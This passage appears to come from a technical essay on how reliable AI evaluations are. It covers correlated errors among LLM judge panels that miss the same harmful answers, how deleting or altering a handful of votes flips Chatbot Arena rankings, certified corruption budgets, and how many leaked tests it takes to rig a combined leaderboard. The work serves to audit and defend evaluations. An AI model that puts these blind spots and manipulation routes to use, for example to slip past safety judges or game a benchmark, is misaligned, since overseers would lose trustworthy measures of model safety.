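n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

independent judges. This can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the tester adds. For *RoPoLL*'s panels of three it is about 1.5, which is too few for the theorem's version for correlated judges to guarantee anything.

Newer models share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right on 68% of those pairs, while the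 average judge was right on 71%. Adding eight weaker or differently trained judges raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71.3%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found about the same number of effective judges on RewardBench.

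A majority vote cannot correct a blind spot that all the judges share. In an invented example, two panels have judges who each miss 20% of harmful answers. Misses are independent in the first panel, while in the second all the judges miss the same 10% of harmful answers and their remaining misses are independent. The second panel's errors therefore have a correlation of 0.44 between judges.

| Judges | Harmful answers the majority misses, independent errors | Harmful answers the majority misses, shared blind spot |
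|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Every judge wrongly grades the answers in the blind spot, even though each is wrong on only a fifth of harmful answers overall. The share of contaminated grades on those answers is therefore far above the breakdown point of one half. The geometric median also fails there, because the false grades are the majority.

The share of failures that every judge misses also depends on the model being tested. If half of a model's harmful answers fool every judge, the panel misses at least half of the model's failures. This could happen if the developer trained the model on verdicts from similar judges, because the remaining failures would tend to be the ones those judges miss.

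Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. On eight datasets of factual claims, a selector trained this way chose the plain majority every time.

A tester can avoid modelling the correlation by treating the panel's final verdict as the verdict of one judge. People label a sample of the tested model's answers, and the tester measures the share a of harmful answers that the panel catches. If the panel reports a failure rate of q, the true rate is at most q/a, however the judges' errors are related. In the example with nine judges, a is 89.9%, so an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of at most 1.11%. If the panel catches only half of the failures, the true rate could be 2%.

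## How few altered results can change a ranking

A failure rate that is off by a tenth of a percentage point still describes a model well, but an error of that size can put the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose three models answer the 2,000 requests in the running benchmark, and A fails 20, B fails 25 and C fails 60. Swapping A's and B's verdicts on three requests that A passed and B failed gives A 23 failures and B 22, so B ranks first, although each rate has moved by only 0.15 points. Putting C ahead of A in the same way takes 21 requests.

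How many altered results an ordering of two models can withstand depends on the gap between their failure rates. On a leaderboard, the gaps between neighbouring models shrink as more models are added. If 50 models have failure rates spread evenly from 1% to 5% on this benchmark, neighbours differ by 1.6 failures on average.

Statisticians have extended the idea of a breakdown point to rankings. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and defines the breakdown point as the smallest share of votes that an adversary must corrupt to move the combined ranking by a given distance, measured as the number of pairs that change order. For a distance of one pair, the breakdown point usually depends on the closest neighbours in the ranking.

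### The Bradley–Terry model

Many capability leaderboards rank models by votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer or a tie. A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, corrects for this by giving each model i a score θᵢ such that

chance that i beats j = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ) )

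A computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one model's score can be fixed at zero.

An invented example has 300 votes on models X, Y and Z, with 100 for each pair. X and Y split their votes evenly, X beats Z by 75 to 25, and Y beats Z by 74 to 26. With Z's score fixed at zero, the fitted scores are 1.079 for X and 1.065 for Y. X ranks first, although its fitted chance of beating Y is only 50.4%.

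Deleting two of Y's 26 losses to Z changes the scores to 1.108 for X and 1.116 for Y, so Y now ranks first, even though X took part in neither of the deleted votes. Y's estimated chance of beating Z rises only from 74.4% to 75.3%. The order of Y and Z is far more stable, since reversing it would take 37 altered votes.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched real data for such votes in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Trying every set of deletions would have taken far too long, so they used an approximation from robust statistics called an influence function.

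The method first fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and picks two closely ranked models. For each vote, it calculates how fast the gap between their scores would change if that vote counted slightly less. It then deletes the votes that, by this measure, do most to hold the order in place, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check whether the order actually changes. On about 50,000 votes, this takes under three minutes on a laptop.

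A vote's influence depends partly on how surprising the vote is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss shifts its score 19 times as much as a win does. Losses to weak opponents can therefore decide which of two strong models ranks first.

This is what happened on Chatbot Arena. Deleting 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the top model. In both votes GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, and without those losses it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led at first, but deleting a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have been ahead.)

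One of the two prompts asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other asked for C++ project ideas. Both times GPT-5.1, which Huang and colleagues used as a judge, picked the GPT-4 answer as the one a typical user would have preferred. The votes may well be mistakes, but deleting only those two would be a poor correction, because the other GPT-4 version presumably lost some questionable votes too.

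Random deletions affect rankings much less than chosen ones. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets they studied, the top model stayed first in every trial. Whether contamination is random or chosen therefore matters at least as much for rankings as for low failure rates.

### Why MT-bench was steadier

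Changing the top model on MT-bench from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required dropping 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are harder to change than Chatbot Arena's because MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, mostly graduate students, while Chatbot Arena takes prompts and votes from anyone.

The gap between the models may matter more. Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, and they then had to delete 38 more votes to change the top-ranked model. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. MT-bench compares only six models, so models next to each other in its ranking may be further apart.

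Sports results also suggest that a small gap between the top competitors makes a ranking easy to change. Basketball results don't depend on voters' judgments, yet deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. Expert voters and better questions could still help indirectly, by making real differences between models easier to see.

Confidence intervals give a ranking limited protection against a few altered results. Chatbot Arena's operators also publish a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap. Deleting 29 votes changed which models were in first place. The intervals account for sampling error, which is a poor guide to how much a ranking depends on a few particular votes.

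### Dropping, adding and altering results

In the three-model example, deleting one of X's wins over Y produces an exact tie, and so does adding one win for Y over X. Changing one of X's wins into a win for Y does both, which puts Y in the lead. Altering a result therefore has about twice the effect of dropping or adding one.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for all three kinds of change in much the same data. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top model. "None found" means the search found no way to replace it within a limit of 5% of the results.

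| Data | Results | Dropped, Huang and colleagues | Dropped, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Altered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

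Both teams refitted the model after making the changes and confirmed that they replace the leader. But a smaller set of changes may exist that neither search found. On WebDev Arena, one search needed 179 deletions and the other needed 18. Huang and colleagues describe one reason a search can miss a smaller set, called masking, in which several votes have a large effect together but look unimportant one at a time. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on the number of changes needed, and "none found" does not prove that a ranking is safe.

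Leaderboards also lose many results at once when their operators retire a model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes from the Chatbot Arena data. Of the remaining 63 models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten positions. Doing the same with MT-bench removed 30.3% of the votes but did not change the ranking.

### A certificate for an ordering

These searches can show that a ranking is fragile but not that it is sound. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, October 2026) presents a method that provides a guarantee. For the claim that one model is better than another, it calculates a corruption tolerance. If the tolerance is 29, then either the claim is true or more than 29 results are corrupted, and this statement has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The corruption tolerance plays the same role as the contamination tolerance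 used here for other claims, but it is a number of results rather than a share of them, and it already allows for sampling error.

The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit and bets on model A against its rival at every item. In one version, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if A wins, multiplied by 0.5 if A loses, and unchanged if the two tie. If A is no better than its rival, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.

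A corrupted result can only help so much. A forged win, added to the data from outside, multiplies the wealth by 1.5. Altering a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.5 with 1.5, which triples the wealth. The tolerance is the largest number b for which

wealth / 1.5ᵇ ≥ 20 for forged results
wealth / 3ᵇ ≥ 20 for altered results

We can apply the method to models A and C from the start of this section by counting a win whenever one model passes an item that the other fails. Suppose both models fail 15 items, C alone fails another 45, and A alone fails another 5. The wealth is then 1.5⁴⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 2.6 million, and A's lead has a tolerance of 29 forged or 10 altered items. For A against B, suppose both fail 15 items, B alone fails another 10, and A alone fails another 5. The wealth is then only 1.8, so the method does not certify A's lead, even though A has five fewer failures.

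Khosravi and Huo run 14 bets of different sizes in parallel, because small bets suit narrow leads and give larger tolerances in the long run. For a finished set of results, they also give the exact number of forged or altered results that a lead can withstand, without allowing for sampling error. A lead of Δ net wins withstands Δ − 1 forged results, or Δ/2 − 1 altered ones, with Δ/2 rounded up. A leads C by 40 net wins, so the lead withstands 39 forged results or 19 altered ones. Out of 2,000 items, these are just below the 2% and 1% found earlier for comparing a model that fails 1% of items with one that fails 3%.

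### Which adversaries the certificate covers

The lower figure, for forged results, is valid only if the adversary chooses which results to corrupt before seeing how they would have turned out, as with fake votes. The higher figure also covers an adversary who alters each result after seeing it, or who knows every result in advance. Khosravi and Huo place a developer who has trained on a benchmark in the last group, because the developer can know every item beforehand. For leaked safety items, the relevant tolerance for A over C is therefore 10, or 0.5% of the benchmark.

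The adversary can see every published tolerance and may corrupt any number of results, all at once if it chooses. Many earlier methods assume a fixed rate of corruption at every step, so a sudden burst can defeat them. In replays of Chatbot Arena data with 400 rigged votes, an ordinary confidence interval supported a false ordering in essentially every run. The certificate that matched the type of corruption supported one in about 1% of runs. The certificate for forged votes failed every time when the adversary altered votes instead, so a leaderboard's choice of certificate matters.

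Choosing the best of several private versions also lowers a model's tolerance. Khosravi and Huo mention a developer that tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before publishing one. If A were the best of 27 versions, the wealth would have to reach 27 × 20 = 540 instead of 20, and A's tolerance against C would fall from 29 to 20 forged items, or from 10 to 7 altered ones.

Khosravi and Huo analyzed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For well-separated pairs of models, they certified that the order would hold despite about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. For the closest of the four pairs they followed over time, the limit was about 200 forged votes. When they made claims about all pairs at once, which requires stronger evidence for each, they could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

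Fixed benchmarks did worse at the top of the ranking. The method could not certify the order of the first two models on any of five difficult benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench Verified, when it covered all pairs at once. No claim about the top five models withstood more than seven contaminated items. The leading models may still be in the right order, but the data is not enough to establish it.

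### Combining many tests into one ranking

Leaderboards often combine several tests, and the rule for combining them also affects how much contamination it takes to change the ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. They calculate how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training gives the model a perfect score on those tests and changes nothing else.

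The comparison covers four rules for ranking models on a leaderboard. The first two rank models by average score and by median score. The third, mean win rate, replaces each score with the share of models it equals or beats, then averages those shares. The fourth, pairwise majority, requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half the tests.

An invented example shows why the rules differ. Ten models take 24 tests. The leader scores 80% on every test, and our model scores 60% and comes sixth on every test. Under the average, our model needs 12 leaked tests to tie with the leader, because a perfect score on a leaked test puts it 20 points ahead, which offsets being 20 points behind on another test. The median and pairwise majority also require 12, because our model ties with the leader once it beats it on half the tests. Mean win rate requires 20, because our model finishes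 just one place above the leader on each leaked test and five places below it on every other test.

Gordienko and colleagues used real scores from 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and from 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The table gives the number of tests needed for the median model and the share of models that could reach first place with five tests or fewer.

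| Rule | MMLU, tests needed | BIG-Bench Hard, tests needed | MMLU, five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard, five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

The median beat the average on MMLU but did slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, so its reputation for robustness is not a reliable guide here. Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate for a typical model. But a typical model is far from the top, and the realistic danger is a strong model that needs only a few altered results to reach first place. For models within five tests of first place, pairwise majority did as well as mean win rate on MMLU and slightly better on BIG-Bench Hard.

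Under mean win rate, a model's position can change when the leaderboard adds or removes other models, and small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. Partly for these reasons, the maintainers of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

The second problem is likely to be worse for safety tests, because many models have failure rates close to zero. Suppose a leaderboard combines 20 tests of 1,000 requests each, and on one of them ten models fail 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 requests. Hiding the last model's ten failures moves it from last place to first on that test, but lowers its average failure rate over all 20 tests by only 0.05 percentage points. Mean win rate is therefore hard to manipulate by training on whole tests, but easier to change with a few leaked items on a test where the scores are close together.

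### Safety leaderboards

Most of this evidence concerns capability, but the number of altered results needed to close a gap between two models is calculated the same way whatever the results measure. Some weaknesses of voting do not apply when a leaderboard ranks models by their failure rates on the same requests. A third model's results cannot affect the order of the other two, and retiring a model does not reorder the rest. These problems return if the leaderboard uses win rates or asks judges which of two answers is safer.

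Safety rankings are probably more fragile in one respect, because low failure rates leave little room between models. On the running benchmark, one model needs at least 41 fewer failures than another, a gap of just over two percentage points, for their order to withstand any alteration of 20 items, or 1% of the benchmark. Among models with failure rates between 1% and 6%, at most three can all be that far apart from one another, however many the leaderboard lists.

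In the comparison described at the start, contamination mostly raised the scores of all 47 public models together and seldom changed their order. Rankings are vulnerable when contamination affects models unequally, which could easily happen with a leaked safety test if one developer trains on the requests its model failed and another does not.

Wrong verdicts can also favour one model. If the AI judges on a panel tend to miss the same kind of harmful answer, and one model gives that kind of answer more often, the errors will mostly favour that model instead of cancelling out. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference in fragility between rankings based on human votes and those based on AI judges, but they studied deletions and did not measure how often the judges were wrong.

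The search for influential results could be a useful audit for a safety leaderboard. In the example, models A and B received different verdicts on only 15 items. A person can read both answers to each item in an afternoon and correct any misjudgements. This would not find items where the judge missed harmful answers from both models, or refusals that one model learned from leaked items.

Private items can test for leaks only if the gap between two models' failure rates is wide enough. A tester needs about 770 private requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 1% and 1.25%, the tester needs about 28,000. Few testers could write that many, so a leaderboard would do better to list A and B as tied.
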